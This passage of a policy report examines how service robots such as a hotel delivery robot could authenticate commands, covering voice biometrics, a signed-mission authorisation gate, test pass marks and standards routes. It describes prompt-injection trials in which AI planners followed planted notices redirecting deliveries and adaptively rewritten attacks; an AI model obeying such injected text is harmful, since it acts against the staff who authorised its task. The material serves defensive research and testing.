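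NIST's guidelines state that "Biometric comparison based on voice SHALL NOT be used." NIST allows other biometric checks only together with a physical authenticator, such as a phone or security key, and requires a non-biometric alternative for everyone. In July 2026, the Kantara Initiative published criteria for certifying services against this part of the guidelines, according to Biometric Update's *Kantara updates digital identity certification criteria for latest NIST revision*.

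NIST's guidelines don't apply to a hotel robot, and the hotel's risk is different because an attacker can try to log in to a government website from anywhere but has to stand near the robot to speak to it. Still, the cloning results make NIST's objection to voice hard to dismiss. A maker could reasonably use a voice check to choose how the robot greets someone, but should require a staff phone or card before the robot changes a destination.

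Two other NIST rules are awkward to apply to robots. Someone who looks at a camera may not mean to authorise anything, so NIST also requires a deliberate act, such as pressing a button. The manager could tap the robot's screen before speaking, which would also help the robot attribute the order to the right person. NIST also limits consecutive failures, normally allowing five before a delay of at least 30 seconds. A robot that counted every voice it overheard as a failed attempt would be locked for much of the day, even to the manager.

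### People whom the checks serve badly

Most hotel guests stay too briefly to make enrolment worthwhile. *Human-Inspired Context-Selective Multimodal Memory for Social Robots* (2026) describes a robot that gives each unfamiliar person a new identification number, starts storing memories only after the person volunteers a name, and deletes those memories on request. This is a considerate way to remember returning guests, but it doesn't prove who they are, because a visitor can give any name and the number shows only that the robot has met the same person before. A guest claiming a parcel would still need a code or a room card.

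A robot may misunderstand what children and people with speech impairments say, and it may also fail to recognise their voices. Pekarek Rosin, Gachot and colleagues (2025), in *Talking to Robots*, tested four speech recognition systems on eight collections of recordings, including impaired speech and speakers of different ages. Performance varied widely even though the systems had similar scores on standard tests. The study measured recognition of words, not speakers, so the extent of the problem with recognising voices is less certain. FIDO's optional fairness test limits false rejections to 6 per cent in each age, gender and skin-tone group. It doesn't require a group for speech impairments, though a care home would have good reason to ask for one.

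Authorisation in a family home can also depend on recognising a child. Parents may want the robot to fetch their daughter a book, but not a hot pan. If it can't recognise her reliably, it has to treat her as a stranger and refuse the book, or treat her as a parent and bring the pan. A simple rule that applies to everyone, such as never carrying hot pans near children, may protect her better than a voice check.

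Voice and face checks also carry a greater privacy risk than passwords, because nobody can change a voice or a face after a leak. A robot that checks every speaker has to analyse visitors' voices to establish that they are not registered, even though they never agreed to enrol. In 2023 EPIC, an American privacy organisation, urged NIST to prefer checks that run on a person's own device to repeated remote collection, and warned that AI would make biometric checks easier to fool. NIST now recommends local comparison and requires organisations to protect biometric data as sensitive personal information. On a hotel robot, local comparison would keep staff voices off the maker's servers, but someone who stole the robot might also get the voice records.

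### Checking the action against a signed mission

Checking a visitor's voice matters much less if nothing the visitor says can change the hotel robot's delivery. Saidattu Chepuri and Vikas Srivastava designed *AuthGuard-R*, published in September 2026, on this principle. The AI model may propose how to carry out a task, but software outside the model checks every proposal against an order that an authorised person has signed.

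1. The receptionist asks for a parcel to go to Room 101. Software called the mission compiler turns the request into a structured mission, with separate fields for the robot, the permitted actions, the object, the permitted areas and the expiry time, among others.
2. The receptionist checks the mission on a screen and confirms it. The app then adds a digital signature, a code that only the holder of a secret key can produce. Anyone who alters the mission afterwards invalidates the signature.
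3. The robot verifies the signature and gives the task to its vision-language model, which plans a route.
4. On the way, the camera reads the notice redirecting deliveries to Room 110. The model believes it and proposes driving there.
5. Another program converts the proposal into a standard form. Each value keeps its provenance label. The parcel number carries the label "operator", and the new room number carries the label "camera".
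6. The authorisation gate compares the proposal with the signed mission. If any field fails, it rejects the action.
7. A separate safety gate checks for physical danger, such as a blocked route or excessive speed. The robot moves only if both gates accept.

In the paper's notation, Π_M(s, t) is the set of actions that mission M permits when the robot is in state s at time t. The authorisation gate accepts an action only if it belongs to that set. An action may be acceptable at one stage and not at another. For instance, the robot may open its compartment outside Room 101 but not in the lift.

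The table applies this to the notice, with an invented parcel number and times.

| Field | Signed mission | Model's proposal | Source | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Object | Parcel 27 | Parcel 27 | Operator | Accept |
| Destination | Room 101 | Room 110 | Camera | Reject |
| Area | Guest-floor corridors | Guest-floor corridors | Operator | Accept |
| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:10 | Trusted clock | Accept |

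The destination fails two checks because Room 110 is not in the mission and the camera is not authorized to set the destination. The safety gate might well have accepted the trip, because the corridor to Room 110 is as safe as any other. If the room really has moved, the receptionist signs a new version of the mission to replace the old one.

Provenance labels are more useful here than in Steinberg and Gal's experiment because software outside the model enforces them. Chepuri and Srivastava attach a rule to each field. The camera may report that a door is closed, and a trusted sensor may update the robot's position, but neither may change the destination. Ordinary speech has no more authority than a sign, so "Bring that to the bar instead" can't change the destination any more than the notice can, and the robot doesn't need to identify the speaker.

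The design also covers the other orders. The signed mission names one robot and contains a single-use number, so a stranger online can't copy the mission to another robot or repeat the delivery. Riskier jobs can require a second signature from a supervisor, which might suit the delivery of a guest's medicine. A few emergency actions, such as stopping or calling for help, can have standing permission, so the robot can still obey a passer-by who shouts "stop".

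### What the trials measured

Chepuri and Srivastava first wrote 11 unauthorised actions by hand, deliberately making each one physically safe. Because the actions were safe, a safety gate alone accepted all 11, while the two gates together rejected them all. The first result illustrates that a safe action can still be unauthorised, but it doesn't measure how often attackers could exploit this.

They then gave two AI models, Claude Haiku 4.5 and the smaller, openly available Qwen2.5 7B, a signed mission and a conflicting instruction from an untrusted source such as a printed note or an audio transcript. In half of the 240 trials, the conflicting instruction had fixed wording. In the other half, another AI model rewrote it after seeing the tested model's previous answer.

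| Planner | Followed fixed wording | Followed rewritten wording | Blocked by the gate |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 11 of 60 | 12 of 60 | 23 of 23 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 50 of 60 | 36 of 60 | 86 of 86 |

Altogether, the planners followed the injected change in 109 trials, and the gate blocked all 109 actions. In the 40 trials most like the hotel notice, where the instruction replaced the mission's goal, the planners complied 17 times, 16 of them with Qwen. Claude accepted a substitute object much more often, including in all ten trials with fixed wording. A hotel robot using Claude might therefore ignore a false room number but still deliver the wrong parcel.

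The 109 blocked actions are good evidence that the software works as its designers intended, but weaker evidence about other kinds of attack, because the trials repeated only six types. Ten repetitions are informative about a planner, whose output varies, but add little about a gate that always returns the same result for the same action.

Chepuri and Srivastava also offer a mathematical proof that an attacker who controls the planner and everything the robot sees or hears can get an unauthorised action past the gate only by forging a signature or by finding two missions that produce the same digital fingerprint. The attacker's chance of success is at most the sum of the chances of doing each, and modern cryptography makes both negligible. The proof assumes that the mission is correctly written, that the checking software has no faults and that the robot knows where it is. In practice, most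 problems are likely to arise when one of these assumptions is false.

### Where a signed mission can still fail

The translation from speech into a mission is the most vulnerable step. If the compiler turns "101" into "110" and a busy receptionist confirms it without looking, the gate will still send the parcel to the wrong room. The screen has to make the destination hard to miss. The signature, like a login, doesn't prove who was holding the phone, so a fingerprint or face check on the phone would help.

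A mission can also permit too much. If the receptionist signs "deliver parcels on the guest floors", a trip to Room 110 is authorised and the notice succeeds. Broad missions will tempt hotels because they save work. In one early trial, the gate allowed a robot to return to its base because the mission didn't require its battery to be low. After the researchers added that condition, the gate rejected the same action.

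Narrow missions can instead block legitimate actions. If a robot may use only one corridor and a cleaner's trolley blocks that corridor, the robot will stop until someone signs a change to the mission, even in the middle of the night. There is little evidence on how often such refusals occur. Chepuri and Srivastava tested only seven legitimate actions, and the gate accepted them all. A gate that wrongly refused one legitimate action in ten would still accept all seven almost half the time (0.9⁷ ≈ 0.48). Before relying on the gate, a hotel would want to see it tested on hundreds of ordinary deliveries, including genuine changes of room.

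No robot moved in any of these trials, even in simulation. The planner produced an action as text, and the gate accepted or rejected it. The test software also assigned the provenance labels, which is easier than keeping them attached while a real robot combines camera images, speech and memory. If the robot's map is wrong, its recorded location may be outside Room 101 when it is actually outside Room 103, and the gate would let it open the compartment.

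### Other ways to check actions

Several other designs also put a check between the AI model and the motors, but most focus on preventing danger. RoboGuard checks a plan against safety rules for the surroundings and repairs unsafe steps. SafeGate gives each task a contract, with conditions that must hold before and during the work and others that make the robot abort. A third approach, runtime governance, enforces general policies outside the model. According to Chepuri and Srivastava, RoboGuard has no signed limits on a mission and SafeGate covers them only partly. They designed a rival system, AuthGuard-R, and compared the features on paper, but have not yet run the other systems under the same attacks. It is unconfirmed whether anyone outside their team has tested AuthGuard-R.

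Role-based control is simpler and more familiar. Each account has a role, and each role has a list of permitted commands, so a receptionist may send deliveries and a cleaner may only move the robot aside. *AgentRob* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) describes software that reads forum posts mentioning a robot, extracts the command and has a Unitree robot dog or humanoid carry it out. The paper proposes that only accounts with a "robot operator" role should be able to post commands, while everyone may read the reports. The prototype currently checks only whether a post mentions the robot, so anyone who can post on the forum can move it.

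Roles would keep out the stranger online and limit what someone could do with a cleaner's stolen account. They would not stop the printed notice, because the receptionist's role allows deliveries to every room, and a model that changes the room from 101 to 110 stays within that role. A hotel could use roles to decide who may sign a mission and use the signed mission to decide where the parcel may go.

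## Authentication requirements that a test laboratory could check

A regulator who wants robots to refuse a stranger's orders needs to set a test and a pass mark, because a laboratory can't fail a robot on a general duty alone. The European Commission's *Draft standardisation request to the European Committee for Standardization* (2024), a forerunner of the request it adopted in 2025, calls for standards with test methods, or other approaches that people can verify and repeat. "No printed notice shall change the delivery address in 299 attempts" comes much closer to this than "The robot shall resist unauthorised commands", which is too vague to test.

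### How many trials a pass mark needs

An authorisation gate can pass every trial in a test and still fail some of the time. The gate in *AuthGuard-R* blocked all 109 unauthorised actions that reached it, but a gate that let through one in 50 on average would have an 11 per cent chance of doing the same (0.98^109 ≈ 0.11).

Suppose a robot fails each trial with probability p, and the trials are independent. The chance of n trials without a failure is (1 − p)^n. The 95 per cent upper bound on the failure rate is the value of p at which this chance falls to 5 per cent:

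(1 − p)^n = 0.05, so p = 1 − 0.05^(1/n)

For small p this is close to 3/n, because the natural logarithm of 0.05 is about −3. The table shows how many trials a robot must pass without a failure, and how long they would take at five minutes each.

| Failure rate to rule out | Trials with no failure | Testing time |
|---|---|---|
| 10% or more | 29 | About 2 hours |
| 5% or more | 59 | 5 hours |
| 1% or more | 299 | 25 hours |
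| 0.1% or more | 2,995 | 250 hours |
| 0.01% or more | 29,956 | 2,500 hours |

By this calculation, the gate's failure rate could still be as high as about 2.7 per cent, even though it blocked all 109 actions it was tested on. In the other 131 trials, the AI models ignored the injected instruction, so the gate had nothing to block. Across all 240 trials, the upper bound on the failure rate of the model and gate together is 1.2 per cent. The combined figure matters more to a hotel, but the gate's own figure is more useful to a maker who plans to replace the model.

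Both figures assume independent trials. A laboratory learns less from ten runs of one notice than from one run each of ten notices. To allow for this, statisticians divide the number of trials by 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of runs per notice and ρ measures how alike their results are, from 0 to 1. With 30 notices, ten runs each and a ρ of 0.5, 300 trials count as only about 55, and the upper bound rises from 1 per cent to more than 5 per cent. The 109 blocked actions came from five kinds of attack. In 40 more trials, the attacker tried to make the models use a tool or sensor that the mission had not granted. The models never did, so those trials didn't test the gate.

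A test that allows no errors also fails some good robots. A robot that errs once in 1,000 attempts has only a 74 per cent chance of completing 299 trials without an error. If the laboratory runs 473 trials and allows one error, it still rules out an error rate of 1 per cent, and the same robot's chance of passing rises to 92 per cent.

Statistics can't determine which failure rate is acceptable. *A Pathway Study for Future Humanoid Standards* (Prather and Keller, 2025), which reports the findings of a study group at the IEEE, an international engineering society, leaves acceptable malfunction rates as an open question. A limit of 1 per cent is a reasonable starting point for parcels. It is too high for medicine, because it would allow about one success every 20 weeks if visitors tried to redirect a robot five times a week.

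### Eight candidate requirements

The table gives a possible wording and pass mark for each requirement. "Published" means that an existing proposal or standard contains the main idea, and "inferred" means that the idea follows from the cases and experiments. All the pass marks are inferred.

| Subject | Proposed wording | Pass mark | Origin |
|---|---|---|---|
| Channels | The maker shall list every channel that can carry a command, and the commands each may carry. | No working channel is missing from the list | Inferred |
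| Heard or seen text | Speech and writing may inform the robot but shall not change its task, destination, object or permissions without authorisation. | No unauthorised change in 299 attempts | Published |
| Permissions | The robot shall accept a command only from a source whose role permits that command on that robot. | Refuses every forbidden combination | Published |
| Old commands | The robot shall refuse repeated, expired and withdrawn commands. | Refuses every one, including after a restart | Published |
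| Stop and restart | Anyone nearby shall be able to stop the robot. Only an authorised source may restart it. | In 299 attempts each: no missed button press, at most eight missed shouts, no unauthorised restart | Open stop published, restricted restart inferred |
| Log | The robot shall record the source, channel and time of every command it accepts. | Every entry is correct and every alteration shows | Published |
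| Failed identity service | A robot that cannot check a source shall accept no new task from it, but shall keep a short list of emergency actions. | No new unchecked task, and every emergency action works | Published |
| Updates | The maker shall repeat the affected tests after changing the model, its instructions, its tools or the checking software. | Same as in the original test | Inferred |

Most of the published ideas come from *AuthGuard-R*, which proposes them as parts of one system, not as rules for every robot. Role-based permissions also appear in IEC 62443-4-2, and EN 18031 already includes a replay test for some network messages.

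To check the maker's list of channels, the laboratory sends a harmless command, such as turning on the spot, through every channel it can find, including the app, Bluetooth, the maintenance port, speech, a printed sign and the link to the lift. The robot fails if it obeys a command sent through a channel that the maker didn't list. No laboratory can prove that a hidden channel doesn't exist, but a signed list would give an authority clear grounds to act if somebody later finds one.

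Testing the rule on heard or seen text requires paired trials. In one, the robot's camera reads a notice that says to move the delivery to Room 110. In the other, a receptionist with the right permission approves the same move. *AuthGuard-R* recommends such pairs because a robot that refuses every change would pass the first trial but be useless to the hotel. The laboratory can also put an invented word in a notice and search the robot's records for it, to check whether text from the camera has entered a field reserved for staff orders.

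Makers may object that information and commands overlap. A sign that reads "Lift out of order" should change the robot's route. The proposed wording allows this because it lets a sign change the route within the permitted area, but not the destination. An evacuation notice is a harder case and probably needs its own rule.

To test permissions, the laboratory needs two robots of the same model and two owners' accounts. It tries each account on the other owner's robot, both through the app and by sending messages straight to the maker's server. This test would have exposed the ownership faults at Pudu, DJI and Yarbo. Four roles, 12 commands and two robots give only 96 combinations, so the laboratory can try them all. It should also send a small robot's approved command to a stronger model, because both may have a "move object" command but the stronger robot can do far more damage. Small hotels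 where everybody shares an account will dislike the extra administration, which makers could reduce by supplying a few ready-made roles.

A robot that refuses a repeated command may accept it after a restart if the restart has wiped its record of used commands. The laboratory should repeat old commands after a power cut, after restoring a backup and after setting the clock back. If the robot accepts spoken orders, the laboratory should also play it a recording of the manager. But expiry times can interrupt legitimate work, for instance when a robot waits an hour for a lift. A warning on the receptionist's phone, with a button to extend the job, would solve most such cases.

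People of different ages, heights and speaking abilities should take part in the stop test, in both quiet and noisy rooms. Prather and Keller note that a button on a humanoid's body helps only if the person who needs it can safely approach and touch the robot. Cutting the power can also be dangerous, because a two-legged robot may fall, and the humanoids in their study weigh 66 kg on average. The laboratory therefore has to record both whether and how the robot stops. Hotels may object that people will misuse a stop function that anyone can use, but staff can limit the delay by restarting the robot quickly.

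To test the log, the tester gives commands from known sources, checks the entries against them, and then edits, deletes and reorders some entries to see whether the changes are detected. *AuthGuard-R* links each entry to the one before it with a digital fingerprint, so a change to one entry alters all the later fingerprints. An intruder could still replace the whole log, so the robot must regularly store the latest fingerprint somewhere else. Privacy is the main objection, since a delivery log can reveal who stayed in which room. Makers can record account numbers instead of voices, encrypt the entries and delete them on a fixed schedule.

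To test how a robot handles a failed identity service, the laboratory disconnects the network, crashes the checking program or delays its replies while the robot is on a delivery, and then sends new commands. The AI model's proposals must not reach the motors just because the program that checks them has crashed. The emergency list in *AuthGuard-R* includes stopping, releasing a dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position and calling for help. Care homes have a serious objection, because an internet fault could leave residents without meals or medicine. To address this, the robot could finish any job that staff approved before the fault and check a staff card locally before accepting a new job.

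Retesting would probably cost makers the most. *From Language Models to World-Acting Systems* (Zhu and Cai, 2026) treats the model, the software around it, the environment and the person who delegates the work as one system, and points out that changing the available commands or feedback can alter results even if the model stays the same. New standing instructions could therefore make a retest as necessary as a new model would. Makers that update their robots every week will object to 25 hours of trials each time. A laboratory could rerun most of the trials automatically with stored images and sound, then repeat a sample on a real robot. If only the model has changed, the laboratory could skip the tests of old commands, permissions and logs, provided that software outside the model enforces those rules.

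### Attackers who adapt and robots that refuse too much

A robot that passes 299 fixed trials may still fail often against someone who watches its responses and tries again. The upper bound on its failure rate applies only to attacks like those in the test, whereas an attacker looks for a wording that works and then reuses it. Even without adapting, someone who makes 100 independent attempts against a robot with a 1 per cent failure rate has a 63 per cent chance of succeeding at least once.

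The laboratory should test with both fixed instructions and ones rewritten by another model, and apply the pass mark to each set separately, because an average could hide a weakness. Dorzhiev's text filter, for example, blocked every known attack but missed about a tenth of the disguised ones. In the *AuthGuard-R* trials, Claude Haiku 4.5 ignored all ten fixed instructions that posed as an authorised update, but followed two of the ten rewritten ones. Qwen2.5 7B, by contrast, followed fewer rewritten instructions than fixed ones.

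The result also depends on what the attacker knows. *AuthGuard-R* distinguishes attackers who see only the robot's behaviour, attackers who know its general design and attackers who know every rule but none of the secret keys. A laboratory could give its testers the design documents and a fixed amount of time, such as 40 hours. The 3/n calculation doesn't apply to this test because each attempt builds on the last. Two laboratories may also reach different results if one has more skilled testers. Even so, if people who know the design attack it for a week and fail, that is useful evidence that a fixed list of tests can't provide.

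A robot that never moves would score well if a laboratory tested only its resistance to attacks. *AuthGuard-R* therefore combines the share of attacks that fail, A, with the share of legitimate tasks that the robot completes, B, in a single score, 2AB/(A + B). A robot that refuses everything scores zero. But a robot with 90 per cent for A and 99 per cent for B gets the same score as one with 99 per cent for A and 90 per cent for B. Separate pass marks for A and B are better, because a hotel might accept one of these robots and not the other.

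A laboratory could run 299 ordinary, legitimate jobs, including genuine changes of room, and allow at most eight wrongful refusals. That would keep the upper bound on the refusal rate below 5 per cent. The existing evidence is much weaker, because the *AuthGuard-R* test had seven legitimate actions, which can rule out only refusal rates above about 35 per cent.

Tests should also include real alarms, because the models in Steinberg and Gal's experiment missed nearly all genuine warnings when instructed to ignore sounds. A laboratory could use a dummy with its sleeve caught in the compartment door, theatrical smoke and a real puddle, and mix these with recorded false alarms. It should set a separate pass mark for each kind of hazard, so that a robot cannot pass by responding well to puddles while ignoring a trapped person.

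### Objections to compulsory authentication

Small makers have the most obvious reason to complain, because two sets of 299 trials take about 50 hours of robot time, not counting preparation, repairs or retests. Techman Robot (2026), a Taiwanese robot maker, announced in October that it had been certified to level 2 of IEC 62443-4-2 after an independent test by the testing company DEKRA. Outside security testing is therefore practical for at least one established maker, but this doesn't show that a company with five employees could afford it.

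The best way to limit the burden of testing is to make the amount depend on what the robot can do. A robot with four buttons and no microphone needs no speech trials, and one without an arm or a locked compartment has fewer commands to check. The software can also be small. The core of the *AuthGuard-R* prototype has about 1,800 lines of code, although a product would need more work on reliability and support. The European Commission asked in its draft for clear, succinct standards that small firms can apply. Frequent retests remain a burden, and shared test recordings would reduce it more than shorter documents would.

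A stronger objection is that authentication could make robots harder to use. Interviews with 12 non-engineers in Prather and Keller's study revealed a demand for robots that understand people with communication impairments, such as those caused by a stroke. A voice check could exclude these people. Hotel guests would also have little patience with a robot that asked for a code before giving directions to the lift.

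A robot can avoid both problems without obeying everyone. It can let anyone greet it, ask for directions or ask it to move aside, but require approval for a change of destination. A care-home resident who can't speak clearly could choose from pictures on a tablet, and staff could authorise a list of everyday requests in advance. To check whether this works, a laboratory must report results for each group. If 15 of the 299 legitimate tasks come from people with impaired speech, the robot could refuse eight of them, more than half, and still meet the overall pass mark. To rule out a refusal rate of 5 per cent for one group, the laboratory needs 59 tasks from that group with no wrongful refusal.

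Tests also go out of date quickly. *Physical AI commercialization's safety gap* (Hsu, 2026) argues that existing safety frameworks suit predictable machines in controlled environments, not machines that make decisions in changing ones. A list of 299 notices written today would soon be used to train the next model. The standard could instead specify the outcome, the number of trials and the rules for choosing them, while laboratories keep adding new notices to a shared collection.

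Keeping some of those notices secret would make the test harder to game, but it conflicts with the demand for methods that others can repeat. One compromise is to publish each set after use and draw a new set for the next robot using the same written procedure. Another laboratory could then repeat the old test exactly and check that the new one is about as difficult.

The last common objection is that rules may favour one design. A standard that required signed missions would help companies that sell such software and exclude simpler solutions, such as a keypad behind the reception desk. The Commission's draft describes harmonised standards as technology-neutral and based on performance. The wordings proposed here mostly follow that principle by specifying the result and letting the maker choose the method.

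These requirements somewhat favor makers who separate planning from control. Some AI models turn camera images directly into movements, without first producing a step such as "go to Room 110" that other software can compare with an order, so their makers would find it harder to pass. A regulator could accept that disadvantage for robots that carry medicine or open doors, since a design that nobody can check is a poor choice for those jobs, but the same rule would be hard to justify for a robot that only tidies toys.

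### Where regulators could put the requirements

The choice of route affects who must comply, and also which of the eight requirements can have legal force.

| Route | Force | Would it cover the hotel robot? | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU delegated act on AI in machinery | Binding | Only if its AI counts as high-risk | Unlikely to contain detailed tests |
| Harmonised standard | Voluntary, with a presumption of conformity | Yes, through the European version of ISO 13482 | Can't impose general duties on makers |
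| ISO working draft 25874 | Voluntary | No, if ISO 13482 covers the robot | Narrow scope |
| UL certification | Voluntary unless a buyer or authority demands it | Probably | No presumption of conformity in the EU |
| Security label | Voluntary | If the maker applies | Weak makers can stay away |

The delegated act, which must apply by August 2028, is the only route here that could bind makers directly. It would suit a short duty, such as preventing unauthorised people from changing a robot's task through any channel. However, a maker may argue that the act does not cover the model choosing delivery rooms because that model is not high-risk AI. Even a well-worded duty would need a standard to set the number of trials and the pass marks.

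Harmonised standards could supply those numbers. In its draft request, the European Commission named service robots among the subjects for new or revised standards and planned a second phase of work lasting until nine years after the request, which would leave time to add a rule left out of the first phase. Under the same draft, standards should take people with special needs into account, and small firms, trade unions and other groups should take part in writing them.

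Under the draft, a standard may not lay down obligations for manufacturers or conformity assessment procedures, apart from a few matters such as documents. This would probably exclude a duty to retest after each update, which would have to go into law or a certification contract instead. A list of channels would be easier to require, because it could form part of the technical file. The draft also limits the effect of clauses on harmless misdeliveries. A committee may include clauses that support no essential requirement, but they give no presumption of conformity, so a manufacturer could ignore them at little legal risk.

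ISO's working draft on rules common to service and industrial robots, *Robotics — Safety requirements* (25874), excludes robots that ISO 13482 or ISO 10218 already covers, as well as medical robots, commercial floor cleaners and robots that carry people. *Safety requirements common to industrial and service robotics*, BSI's notice of the proposal, gives the aim as filling gaps for robots without a safety standard of their own. A rule in this draft could help with a new type of robot that fits neither existing standard, but it would not help with the hotel robot.

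ISO began the project on 12 August 2025, and the comment period on the second working draft has closed. The project is still at an early stage, so a rule on command sources would be easier to add now than later. For the hotel robot, the rule would fit better in the clause on unauthorised use in ISO 13482. But the second edition of that standard is already in the approval phase, so detailed tests would probably have to wait for an amendment or a separate document.

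Makers of humanoids have even less to follow. According to Le Fil Robotique's *Robots humanoïdes* (2026), a guide for Robot Magazine found that none of the five ISO texts it examined on the safety of humanoid and legged robots had been published by September. Prather and Keller want standards bodies to divide the work, with ASTM, an American standards organisation, leading on test methods, the IEEE on performance measures and ISO on safety limits. Their study names malicious control as a risk, but its advice on interaction deals mainly with how robots communicate, stop and accept human supervision. They don't supply a detailed rule on whose orders a robot may follow, though one would fit their plan.

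Consumers have little visible influence on the international standards work. The four outside organisations in liaison with ISO's robotics committee are the IEEE, two robotics federations and a federation of engineers. Consumer groups may still take part through their national standards bodies, but whether any has taken a position on command authentication is unconfirmed.

UL certification could move faster in North America. UL (2020) introduced UL 3300 as an outline for testing consumer and service robots, and listed "external manipulation" and "user classes" among its subjects. Either could lead to a rule about who may command a robot, though external manipulation could also mean pushing or lifting it. According to ANSI's *Service, Communication, Information, Education and Entertainment Robots* (2025), the current edition includes commercial robots that work without a trained person's help,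 which fits the hotel robot. UL Solutions already certifies robots to both UL 3300 and ISO 13482, so it could offer the authentication tests as an addition to either. Prather and Keller also call for UL consumer certification of humanoids in homes.

The US Consumer Product Safety Commission (CPSC) favours cooperation on voluntary standards. Its *Internet of Things (IoT) / Connected Products* describes work with UL, ASTM and others on hazards from connected products. It lists UL 5500, on remote software updates, which would be a natural starting point for a retest rule. The US government has been much stricter about where humanoids are made. Digital Journal's *US government bans humanoid robots manufactured abroad* (2026) reported the ban in July. The ban may keep out some insecure robots, but robots built in the US can obey instructions on a printed notice just as readily as foreign ones.

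Security labels are the easiest route to start, but also the easiest for makers to avoid. In comments to NIST on consumer labels, UL supported voluntary, market-driven schemes and described its own five ratings, from bronze to diamond. A single rating would be a poor guide to command authentication, because a robot with strong encryption could earn a good grade and still take orders from strangers. A more useful label would give the number of unauthorised orders the robot obeyed out of 299, the number of legitimate orders it refused out of 299, and the software version the laboratory tested. Hotels could ask for those three facts in their purchasing contracts without waiting for ISO or the Commission.
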